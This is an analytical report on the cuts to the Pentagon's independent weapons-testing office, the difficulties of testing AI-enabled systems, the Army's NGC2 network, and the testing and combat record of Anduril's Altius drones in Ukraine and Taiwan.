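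The office's independence rests on federal law. Under section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, the director reports to the secretary and Congress, and so does not answer to the generals who want the weapon. Section 4171 requires operational tests of major weapons before mass production. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* describes how the process works. POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group that campaigns for a stronger DOT&E. For a major weapon the usual steps are:

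1. The maker and the government run developmental tests on prototypes, compare the results with the specification, and change the design to fix what went wrong.
2. The programme's managers write a plan for the later tests, and DOT&E approves it or sends it back.
3. The maker builds a first batch to the final design in the factory that will make the rest. This batch is often limited to about 10% of the whole order.
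4. Military testers give the batch to typical users for an operational test under realistic conditions. The law bars the maker from taking part. In separate live-fire tests, the testers shoot at the weapon or with it to see how well it survives and how much damage it does.
5. DOT&E checks that the testers followed the plan, evaluates the results, and reports whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
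6. The secretary decides whether to order the rest.

DOT&E approves the test plan before anyone knows the results, so a programme cannot drop a night exercise, for example, after it goes badly. The ban on the maker taking part matters because an engineer who knows a system well can compensate for its faults during a test without noticing. A soldier with two weeks' training will press the wrong button, and the buyer needs to know what happens then. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after a colonel struggled for years to get the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at a Bradley troop carrier loaded with fuel and ammunition.

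This separation has limits. DOT&E oversees operational tests, but each armed service runs its own, and the testers' careers depend on the service that wants the weapon. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that service leaders have reasons to get weapons into use quickly and without scrutiny. DOT&E also has no veto, though it can make sure that the secretary and Congress know what they are accepting. The Pentagon bought the F-35 fighter in large numbers although DOT&E had reported serious deficiencies. British police chiefs similarly chose a threshold after hearing that the National Physical Laboratory had shown it to be biased.

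### Why AI strains the sequence

The operational test, the director's report and the production decision all assume a finished design. That is reasonable for a rifle, because the ten-thousandth one made is nearly the same as the one soldiers tested. But an AI model's maker may retrain it on new images a month after the test, and the report is then out of date.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a different problem, which also affects models that never change. If a howitzer lands its shells accurately at 10 and 20 kilometres, physics lets a tester predict roughly what it will do at 15. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* explains that no comparable theory exists for machine learning, in which a program learns from examples. A small change in the input can produce a very different output. A model that recognises a truck at noon and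 at dusk may fail to recognise it at four in the afternoon with a tarpaulin over the cab.

Suppose testers want to cover six kinds of vehicle, five kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather and four levels of light. That makes 600 combinations, and testing each one 30 times would take 18,000 trials. With a howitzer, testers can try a few dozen well-chosen combinations and estimate the results for the rest. DOT&E recommends statistical methods for choosing the combinations. These methods also help with AI, but the estimates depend on the assumption that performance changes smoothly from one condition to the next.

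The Pentagon's answer is to treat testing as a continuing process rather than a single event. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental testers, recommends a process that starts with the system's design. Under the department's guidance, testing also has to continue after fielding, and testers should examine the data behind a model as well as the model. In *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), DOT&E issued rules for operational tests of AI. Developmental testers have had a guidebook since February 2025, but according to the department's website, formally approved policy for them "is not yet available".

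DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes collecting results from a system's whole life, including the maker's own tests and early use by troops. It also proposes reducing or even eliminating the divisions between the maker's, developmental and operational tests. Makers would build diagnostic tools into their software so that faults show up early. This approach avoids wasting good data and suits software that changes every few weeks.

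It could also weaken the separation between the maker and the judge. Suppose a target-recognition system fails in 4 of 200 trials run by the maker's engineers (2%), and in 10 of 50 run by soldiers in the rain (20%). Pooling the trials gives a failure rate of 5.6%, which looks much better than 20% but doesn't match any conditions the soldiers will face. DOT&E says it wants rigorous statistics for combining tests, and a good statistician would keep the two rates apart, but someone without a stake in the programme has to check that this was done.

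The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also wants testing to change. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), it writes that testers usually join programmes too late. It compares tests to a "canary in the coal mine" because a bad result often reveals that a programme began with unrealistic promises. Leading companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated short cycles and regularly ask users for feedback. GAO found some of these practices in the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases, but few in the policies that govern most weapons spending. It made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had acted on none by August 2026.

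Early and repeated testing takes more of the testers' time than a single test at the end. An office that has to judge each important new version of a model and read the maker's data seems to need more experts than it did when it mainly judged tanks and ships.

### What the Pentagon cut

Hegseth's order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. It ended the contracts for supporting staff within seven days and put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave. A year later GAO described the effects in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which includes these figures for authorised civilian posts:

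| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89, but press reports put the number of posts before the cut at 126. Both figures come from GAO, which gives 126 as the authorised total in the text of its briefing. The table probably omits some posts from parts of the office that no longer exist. Military Times (2026) reports that the reorganization abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for strategy, policy and emerging technologies, and neither appears in the table. If this explains the gap, the missing 37 posts belonged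 to those directorates, and 126 is the right starting point for measuring the cut.

The cut therefore removed 76% of authorised civilian posts. Some reports described it as just over half because they counted people, including military staff, instead of posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people before the cut, 12 of them military. Hegseth's limit was 45 people, civilian and military combined. The 45 posts in January 2026 are all civilian, so they are a partial recovery, to 36% of the original number.

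Staffing recovered unevenly. The cyber team regained almost all its posts, which should help the office test software. The land team, which would presumably test ground vehicles and soldiers' equipment, still had only 5 of its 19 posts.

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in each of the previous four years. POGO gives a fall from 251 to 152 because it leaves out programmes listed only for live-fire tests. Some of the programmes removed from the list had finished testing, some had merged and the Pentagon had cancelled others, so the drop does not mean that 92 weapons escaped scrutiny. DOT&E removed the rest because it decided that its oversight was no longer necessary.

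DOT&E dropped several programmes from operational testing, including the XM7, the Army's new rifle, which has a computerised sight. In its previous annual report, DOT&E had found that the rifle and sight together were unlikely to get through a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. POGO argues that a weapon with that record, a new size of ammunition and new tactics needs more operational testing. The Army can still run its own tests of the rifle, but DOT&E will not check whether those tests are hard enough.

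Staff have more work even though the list of programmes is shorter. There were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cut, and nearly four in January 2026. The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, unfamiliar kinds of programmes, or both. They lacked expertise in electronic warfare, for example, which includes jamming radio links. They also lost access to a contractor's database of test results for about two months, and had fewer secure rooms for work on secret programmes.

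These officers said the staff losses made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortcomings. They might be expected to say so, having just lost most of their colleagues, but GAO also confirmed the losses from the office's records. Military Times notes that GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the smaller office had missed. That is only slightly reassuring after a year, because an auditor's files don't include undocumented faults.

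### The fast track

Many new systems now avoid the long sequence of tests. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets programmes build a prototype or start fielding a system quickly without some of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E had 15 of about 110 such efforts on its list. Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to watch more of them.

A small, cheap programme may not need the Pentagon's most senior testers, so 15 programmes might be enough if they were the 15 most dangerous. But the law does not explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track programmes, and DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the services could choose the fast track partly to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Services have the most reason to do this when they doubt a weapon would pass. If some do, the programmes DOT&E never sees will be worse on average than those it does. GAO has asked Congress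 to consider whether the law should cover the fast track.

### The case for a smaller office

Hegseth said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, remove functions that were redundant or that the law did not require, and get good weapons to troops faster.

The saving equals about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Pentagon later proposed for 2027. A single large weapon that fails in service could cost more. The claim of duplication is harder to assess. Each service has its own testers, and an outside office that repeated their work would be wasteful. But DOT&E's main job is to check that work, which can look like duplication when it finds no problems. Hegseth mentioned an internal review in his order but did not specify which functions the review found redundant. Warren and Norcross wrote that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to support the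 decision.

Speed is the most serious reason. GAO found that the Pentagon expected its 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. A soldier may die using an old radio while waiting that long for a better one, and test reports do not record such delays. Hegseth openly accepted the trade-off in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He also ordered test oversight reduced across the department.

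The argument depends on how much of the delay comes from testing. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have found no undue delay or expense from DOT&E's work. GAO's account supports this, since a test that reveals a bad design gets blamed for a delay the design caused. Skipping the test would deliver the bad design sooner. But testers can also ask for a perfect trial when a rough one would do, and a report that takes a year comes too late for software that changes monthly. The Pentagon could reasonably have asked DOT&E for shorter, earlier reports, though it is less clear how the office could produce them with a third of its staff.

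The office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield, may also have helped trigger the cuts. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said it did, but Hegseth's order does not mention the shield.

Congress has pushed back a little, with a law for fiscal 2026 that requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to fulfil the office's duties. The Pentagon has since proposed cutting the office's 2027 budget by two-thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft. DOT&E says in its annual report that it has remained objective and independent and has concentrated on what the law requires.

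### NGC2, a network fielded at speed

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, is an example of the faster approach. It replaces separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with shared data, which commanders and soldiers use through applications, some of which use AI. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and other companies. Anduril said it had the prototype working in a field test eight weeks later.

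On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes the memo's findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance. The system kept no log of what users did, so nobody could have traced a leak. It also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had over 200 weaknesses that still needed assessment. Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what," and concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without being noticed.

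Anduril, Palantir and the Army each replied, but none provided a new test result. Anduril said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development, and called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that nobody had found weaknesses in its own platform, which may be true but doesn't cover the rest of the network. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army rank and reduce its security weaknesses. That is a weaker claim than Anduril's, since it leaves open whether some weaknesses remain.

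Meanwhile, Anduril advertised a live exercise in Colorado in which soldiers fired 26 artillery missions with the new system alongside crews using the old one. The company said the crews on the old system struggled with delays, while those on the new one fired "in seconds". Such a side-by-side comparison is a good way to measure speed, but it could not show whether an intruder was reading the target data.

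The Army kept testing the prototype with two divisions over the next ten months. In June 2026 it chose Anduril's version of the shared data layer over one Lockheed Martin had developed in parallel. In July it tested the system with a whole division against a determined opposing force in the Mojave Desert. Lawrence's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) reports that the hardware performed badly in the heat and that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Some of the soldiers' drones had no connection to the network. Army leaders called the test a success. In U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the division's commander calls the system "functional but not optimized", and the Army announces that it is ready to extend the system to other units.

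By September, III Armored Corps in Texas was receiving the basic parts to replace an older network. In October, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, beginning with I Corps, which commands forces in the Pacific. The Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million for applications, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*.

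Whether the memo shows that early testing worked depends on what happened afterwards. An Army official independent of the companies looked at a prototype, found basic faults and described them bluntly while they were still cheap to fix. GAO has been asking the Pentagon to test this way. If the Army had waited for a finished product, it might have discovered the missing access controls only after thousands of soldiers depended on the system. The Army also kept two competing versions until June, which gave it some protection against a bad choice, and it let ordinary units use the system in rough conditions.

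But finding faults early helps only if someone confirms that they have been fixed. Security is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge it even after using the product, because a network with an undetected intruder works just as well as one without. The four applications had more than 625 weaknesses between them. Many were probably harmless, but if the companies fixed 95%, about 31 would remain, and an intruder may need only one. Chiulli, or another official with the same job, was best placed to confirm the repairs. The Army may well have checked them in secret, but it has published no sign of this, so outsiders have only the companies' word and a general statement from Garciga.

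The system also keeps changing. More than 60 companies contribute to it, and the Army intends to add and drop suppliers. If each company updated its product once every three months, the Army would receive more than 240 updates a year, or about one every working day. As Anduril said, the September memo was out of date within weeks. Any later finding that the network is secure will also be out of date within weeks unless the Army checks the updates.

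The July test also left gaps. It showed how the system held up in heat against an active opponent, and the Army was candid about the hardware. But it did not show how the system would perform in the Pacific, where units may be thousands of miles apart with poor and intermittent communications. Anduril itself describes this as a "significantly harder operational problem". The people who declared the test a success were also responsible for delivering the system. DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 has no chapter on NGC2. The omission is not suspicious, because the prototype was only months old when that year ended, but it leaves the public with no independent evaluation to compare with the Army's.

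The contract's first period is worth only $162.8 million, about 9% of the maximum, and the head of the Army formation that fields NGC2 has said that the pace of fielding depends on funding (Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army can therefore treat fielding to I Corps as another large trial and stop if it goes badly. That would be sensible, but someone outside the programme would have to decide beforehand what counts as going badly, and the soldiers would need another way to communicate if the network fails. III Armored Corps has less room for error because it is giving up its older network.

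On the public evidence, the Army was right to test NGC2 early but has not shown that expanding its use was safe. A secret retest with good results would justify the expansion. If there was no retest, the Army fielded the system prematurely, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

### What foreign buyers lose

Other countries have long been able to read DOT&E's findings for free. A small defence ministry considering an American missile could look up how it had performed when American soldiers tested it on ranges the ministry could never afford. Together with GAO's yearly assessments, these reports were the main public source of information on major American weapons programmes, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg.

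On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Readers now officially need a military identity card. A Pentagon official said adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses. This argument is stronger than it would have been ten years ago, because a language model can read 25 reports in minutes. But American law requires the office to produce an unclassified version, and officials had already cleared these reports for release. The watchdog group POGO (2026) found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses, and has published copies. A foreign intelligence service could have found them too, so the change mostly inconveniences less determined readers.

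Old reports therefore remain available, but losing access to new ones matters more. The Pentagon official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports will be public. The Pentagon also blocked publication of GAO's 2026 report on the F-35, which several allied air forces fly. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) says this was the first time publication had been blocked in two decades of such reports.

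Fewer evaluations also make the absence of a bad report weaker evidence that a weapon is sound. Suppose that 20 of 100 American weapons have a serious fault, and that DOT&E finds 80% of the faults in the weapons it examines. If it examines all 100 and publishes what it finds, it names 16 weapons, and 4 of the other 84 are faulty, or about 5%. If it examines half of them, chosen without regard to quality, it names 8, and 12 of the other 92 are faulty, or 13%. If it publishes nothing, a foreign buyer faces the original 20% fault rate. A ministry that keeps treating the absence of a bad report as good news will be wrong nearly three times as often when DOT&E examines half the weapons as when it examines them all, and it may not know that its risk has risen.

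The loss is easy to overstate. Winslow Wheeler, who worked on defence budgets for GAO and the Senate, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already become much less informative than they were under the Bush and Obama administrations. The reports never covered every weapon, and a company can sell a drone abroad that DOT&E has never examined. An export version may have different software from the one the Americans tested. Even an excellent American test assesses a weapon for American crews and plans, which is why a legal reviewer under Article 36 may use another state's data but not simply adopt its conclusion.

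Before it signs a contract, a foreign ministry can still ask the US government for the information it used to read in DOT&E's reports. It could ask whether the weapon was on DOT&E's list, which version the testers used and in what conditions, and whether it can see the results under a secrecy agreement. The Pentagon's reason for withholding the reports, to keep them from adversaries, does not apply to an ally that is about to rely on the weapon. If the US government answers that nobody independent has tested the weapon, the ministry will know that the American purchase is weaker evidence than it looks.

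## Altius drones in Ukraine and Taiwan

A foreign ministry that cannot read American test reports may look instead at how a weapon has performed in war. Combat can be better evidence than a test because the enemy is trying to make the weapon fail. But this helps a buyer only if someone has counted the failures and will share the number. Anduril, the maker of the Army's NGC2 prototype, sent its Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023 and began delivering them to Taiwan in 2025. It has publicly reported hits on Russian targets, but not how many drones they took.

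### What an Altius does by itself

Altius is a small winged drone that soldiers can launch from land, sea or air. Taiwan's first model, the Altius-600M, is a loitering munition that weighs about 12 kilograms. The Altius-700M is larger and carries a much bigger payload, so it can attack better-armoured targets, according to TWZ's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target*.

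*Military Trains on US-Made Altius-600M Attack Drones*, by Hsu and Hiciano, reports that Taiwanese soldiers take an intensive course of about two weeks, in which they learn to design a flight path and write an attack plan on a tablet-like device. The drone then presumably follows the path without anyone steering it. Anduril advertises much more autonomy. *畫面曝光！黑鷹直升機成功發射Altius-700無人機 自主轟炸敵目標* (Liberty Times [自由時報], 2026) describes a video the company released in September 2026, in which a helicopter launches an Altius-700 that works with other drones to search for targets, exchange information and strike autonomously. There seems to be no public information on how much of this Taiwan's drones can do, or whether a soldier has to approve each target.

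Even the range of the Altius-600M is unclear. When the first batch arrived, Taipei Times (2025) gave it as 440 km, with a flight time of up to four hours. Taiwan Security Monitor, a tracker at George Mason University, put it at up to 40 km in March 2026. In November, 愛傳媒's *陸軍無人機比武秀「雙機協同攻擊」 Altius系列將再買2032架* (2026) gave 200 km and about 90 minutes over the target area. The figures may describe different things, because a warhead shortens the flight and a drone may fly further than its crew's radio can reach. One may also be a misprint. A commander needs to know how far the drone can fly while armed and in contact with its crew.

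### What happened in Ukraine

Anduril's first drone in Ukraine was the Ghost, a reconnaissance drone that looks like a miniature helicopter. The company sent about 40 early in the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people, reports that the Ghost struggled against Russian electronic warfare and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. According to a person with direct knowledge, Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time, and that the improved Ghost X, which reached the front in December 2023, solved them.

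In February 2023 the United States announced that it would buy Altius drones for Ukraine through an aid programme, and two people told Reuters that Anduril initially sent about 100 that year. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, was one of the users. Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which summarises an article in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the drones lost communication, missed targets and were vulnerable to Russian jamming. The SBU stopped using them in 2024, but the article did not appear until November 2025.

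Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". That month Britain announced a £30 million package of Altius-600Ms and 700Ms for Ukraine (Jennings, *Ukraine conflict*). Britain's Ministry of Defence later told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy had received the drones and "expressed their satisfaction with them". The ministry had reason to pass on praise for a gift it had arranged, and the navy had reason to be polite to a donor.

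The SBU and the navy may both be right. The British drones were for the Black Sea, where there may be fewer jammers than at the front and a ship is easier to pick out than a truck under trees. They may also have had newer software. Taiwan mainly wants its drones to stop a landing from the sea, so the navy's experience may be more relevant to it than the SBU's, but only if China's jamming is no worse than what the navy faced.

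Some of the evidence against Anduril is weak too. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, compares Luckey's claim with a Ukrainian minister's statement that 96% of the million drones Ukraine deployed in 2024 were Ukrainian-made. The remaining 4% is 40,000 drones, far more than Anduril sent, and a drone's share of the total doesn't measure how often it hits its target.

### Crashes and stalled boats

In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise when boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and stopped. The boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of The Wall Street Journal's account. In a follow-up report, four sailors wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to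 force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping is often the right response when a machine gets instructions it cannot use, but it can be dangerous for a boat with other ships moving around it.

In November 2025 an American military aircraft released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether the drone could fly and conduct surveillance. The drone fell 8,000 feet nose first into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters learned of both crashes from an Air Force summary.

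OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats such failures as malfunctions of AI systems. That grouping is reasonable for a database but doesn't help a buyer, because the failures have different causes and it would take different tests to reveal them.

| Event | What went wrong | Likely kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
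| Ghost in Ukraine, from 2022 | Jamming disrupted flight plans | Navigation and communications |
| Altius with the SBU, until 2024 | Lost contact and missed targets | Communications, perhaps others |
| Ghost X in Germany, January 2025 | Spun out of control and crashed | Airframe: a rotor problem, according to Anduril |
| Drone boats, May 2025 | Rejected inputs and stopped | Control software |
| Two Altius drones in Florida, November 2025 | Fell to the ground | Not public |

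None of these reports clearly involves software choosing the wrong target. That is only mildly reassuring, since a drone that loses contact or crashes early can't make this mistake. Taiwan's waters are full of fishing boats, so if the software picks targets, Taiwan needs to know how often an Altius would confuse one with a landing craft. The combat reports contain no information about this.

### Anduril's reply

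Anduril told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that Altius had flown "more than 2,000 hours" in tests, demonstrations and deployments. It then published a longer reply, and Chomsky quotes it at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote. It said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year and that failures are an essential part of development. The stalled boats had a software fault, which Anduril fixed before testing resumed. In one Altius trial, routine checks found a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Anduril paused the demonstration, and the drone flew successfully two days later.

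This is a good defence of testing early. A company that never crashes a prototype is probably not testing hard enough, and two crashes do not prove that a drone is bad. But the US military was already buying Altius, Ukrainian units had used it in battle, and Taiwan had received 131, so even normal development failures gave customers a reason to ask whether development had finished. The launch tube example also does not explain the two crashes in Florida.

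Anduril also admitted that Altius and Ghost had struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of 10 to 15%. It said Ghost X later met new standards in Ukraine and in the US government's electronic warfare tests. Chomsky's account includes no comparable result for Altius.

The company argues more broadly that an "85 percent solution" today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. This is a strong argument for a country that fears invasion, and even a drone that usually misses may be worth having. But the buyer has to know how often it misses to decide how many to buy and what else to rely on. If 85% of Taiwan's 291 Altius-600Ms hit their targets, that would be about 247 hits. At 15% it would be about 44, and a commander who had planned for 247 would be in serious trouble.

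### Hits and hours without attempts

Luckey's statement about Russian targets could be true at either rate. If each target was worth $10 million, 20 hits would destroy $200 million worth, enough to make the statement true. If Ukrainian crews launched 25 drones to get those 20 hits, the hit rate was 80%. If they launched 200, it was 10%. A buyer can't work out the hit rate from the total damage, however large it is.

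Flight hours have the same weakness, because they don't show how many flights were made. Anduril reported that one American brigade flew the Ghost X for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 flights, or about half an hour each. At that length, 2,000 hours of Altius flying would be 4,000 flights, but at four hours each it would be only 500. Fifty failures would be a failure rate of 1.25% in the first case and 10% in the second. The number of Altius flights is missing, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed.

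Total flight hours also give too much weight to successful flights. A four-hour flight adds 240 minutes to the total, while one that ends in a crash just after release adds about one. A drone model could therefore crash on a third of its launches and still have an impressive number of hours.

A buyer that gets the number of attempts also needs to know what the seller counted as an attempt. To score a hit, a drone has to launch properly, reach the area, stay in contact with its crew, find the target, and strike it and explode. If each of these five steps works 90% of the time, 59% of launches succeed. If jamming lowers the chance of staying in contact to 20% and changes nothing else, 13% succeed. A seller that counted only the drones that found a target could report a 90% hit rate in both cases. The buyer therefore needs the number of drones that soldiers tried to launch and the number lost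 at each step, with separate figures for places with and without heavy jamming.

### What Taiwan could have known

Taiwan bought its drones from the US government, which dealt with Anduril. This is normal for large American arms sales, and it gave Taiwan an official partner with far better access to the evidence than the public had.

| Stage | What Taiwan could have learned from public sources | Who knew more |
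|---|---|---|
| June 2024: US announces a possible sale of up to 291 drones | The maker's specifications, and that the US had bought Altius for Ukraine | Anduril and its Ukrainian users knew how the drones coped with jamming |
| August 2025: first delivery | Luckey's claim about Russian targets, and Britain's purchase | The SBU had stopped using Altius, and the US Navy had a critical report on Lattice |
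| December 2025: US announces a second sale, of 2,032 drones | Press reports about the SBU, the boats and the Florida crashes | Anduril had data on failures, and the Air Force had a summary of the crashes |
| August 2026: Taiwan's ministry awards the second purchase | Its own forces' first hits at sea | Anduril presumably had test results for the new model |

Shephard Media's *Taiwan welcomes first batch of Altius-600M drones* values the first deal at $300 million. Taiwan could hardly have learned about the SBU's decision from the press before taking its first delivery. It could have asked the US government, which had paid for Altius drones for Ukraine, how many of those drones Ukrainian crews had launched and how many had hit their targets. If American officials did not know, that would also have been useful to learn. Taiwan may have asked and received an answer in confidence, in which case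 its decisions were better founded than they look from outside.

By December 2025 Taiwan had good reason to ask about Altius. According to press reports, one of the drone's main combat users had given it up because of jamming, which Taiwan would certainly face in a war with China. The reports did not prove that Altius was a bad weapon.

### Why nobody publishes the numbers

Ukraine's armed forces refused to discuss Anduril's equipment with Reuters, citing laws on state secrets. They have a strong reason for secrecy, because publishing hit rates for each part of the front would show Russia where its jamming worked and let it copy the successful methods elsewhere. Ukraine also depends on foreign weapons, so its officials may hesitate to criticise donated equipment while asking for more.

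Anduril has to protect its users' secrets and has commercial reasons to hide its failures, and outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. The Kyiv Independent reports that American drone makers promote their work in Ukraine to richer armed forces, although Western drones have reportedly done poorly against Russian jamming. One interviewee, Acuna, told the newspaper that companies can embellish because "nobody can fact-check". A company that announces its hits has already decided that some combat information is safe to release. Russia would probably learn little more from the total number of launches of a retired version, since its troops can count the wrecks themselves.

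Governments can also share secret figures privately. Ukraine might worry that figures given to Taiwan would leak to China and from there to Russia, but the United States could pass on a summary without places or dates.

A seller can also let sceptics watch a demanding test. Brandon Tseng of the drone maker Shield AI told GovExec (2024) that his company had flown within 1,000 metres of jammers with no effect on its aircraft. Sceptics in NATO and the United States still insisted on a trial against the enemy. A Ukrainian operator later supported Tseng's account in The Wall Street Journal. The operator's confirmation still does not provide a hit rate, but it is stronger evidence than the seller's word alone.

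### Taiwan's own trials

Taiwan also tested the drones itself. Its army first fired live Altius-600Ms late in 2025. O’Connor (2025), in *Weekly Taiwan Arms Sales Tracker*, reports that this happened in November, with the defence minister watching. PeoPo's *Altius-600M 攻擊型無人機首度實彈射擊 驗證指管整合與部隊操作能量* (2025), published in December, describes a first live firing near the Zhuoshui River. Soldiers flew a training drone to check the airspace and target area, then fired live rounds to see whether they could operate the system, deal with faults and connect it to the army's command network.

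By then Taiwan had received many of the drones, and it had all 291 by March 2026. On 3 June the army fired them at targets at sea for the first time. FTV News (2026) reports more than a dozen shots and a 100% hit rate, based on footage that the military released. It concludes that this dispelled "rumors" that Ukraine had stopped using Altius because of poor accuracy.

The SBU's trouble with the Altius came largely from jamming, and accounts of Taiwan's June trial do not mention any, so the trial does not establish that the drone works under jamming. The sample was also small. All 13 shots hit, but a drone that hits 80% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing that, and one that hits 90% of the time has about a 25% chance. The trial still all but rules out a very low hit rate in easy conditions, and it shows that Taiwan's own soldiers could make the drone work after a short course.

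Reports of the same day's firing can lead a reader to wrongly doubt Altius's perfect score. 自由時報's *南北同步進行無人機實彈射擊 呂坤修上將：從實彈訓練中找出問題* (2026) reports that more than 90% of shots went smoothly but that some munitions missed or failed to explode. These results also cover other drones, which soldiers fired at vehicles in Tainan, and the army's commander discussed the failures there. If all the failures were in Tainan, the perfect score is correct.

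自由時報's *模擬台海地獄景象 陸軍下半年無人機「視距外攻擊」演練* (2026) reports that the army's live firing in the first half of the year was mainly by day, and that the commander wanted night attacks and attacks beyond the line of sight in the second half. 莊's *賴清德視導九鵬三軍聯合實彈射擊 首納攻擊無人機驗證* (2026) reports that in September an Altius-600M hit a target ship in a joint three-service exercise, which President Lai Ching-te praised as a success. An evaluation that 愛傳媒 reported in late November covered area search, target identification and an attack by two drones together. The army said it would use the results to adjust training but published no scores. 愛傳媒 does not mention night attacks or jamming, though the army may have tested both without announcing it.

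A jamming trial could be small because Anduril's figure of 85% is so far above the 10 to 15% hit rate of the early war. Taiwan could fire ten drones under heavy jamming. At least six would hit in 99% of such trials if the true hit rate were 85%, but in only about one in 700 if it were 15%. At the average price in the second purchase, ten drones would cost about $4 million, or half a percent of the contract.

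### Missing chargers and a larger order

The Altius-600Ms also came without chargers, a problem Taiwan could have found without firing anything. The US government had left the chargers out of its formal offer because they were made in China, and 自由時報's *數百架ALTIUS無人機來台有電池卻沒充電器形同癱瘓 國軍急亡羊補牢* (2026) reports that the army noticed only after the equipment arrived. In April 2026 there was still no other supplier, and American technicians had to come to Taiwan to charge the drones.

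The army replied that the drones had arrived fully charged, that each had a spare battery, and that Anduril had now developed a charger without Chinese parts. Wang Ting-yu, a legislator from the governing party, said the critics had left out this solution (Fang and Chung, *Taiwan, US develop non-red charger and battery supply chain*). He added that a Taiwanese manufacturer was starting to produce the batteries and might supply Anduril's customers worldwide. The gap seems temporary, but batteries lose charge in storage, and in a war the technicians might not be able to reach the island. Someone who compared the offer with a list of what a crew needs could have caught the gap in 2024.

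Despite these problems, the ministry announced in late August 2026, before the second-half evaluation, that it was spending NT$26.9 billion (about $853 million) on 2,032 more drones. Of these, 478 are unarmed reconnaissance versions of the Altius-600. The other 1,554 are Altius-700Ms, a model that Taiwan's published trials had not covered. Those trials are some evidence about the 700M, because it shares a basic design with the model tested and the same soldiers may operate both. But the 700M needs its own tests because it is heavier and has a different warhead.

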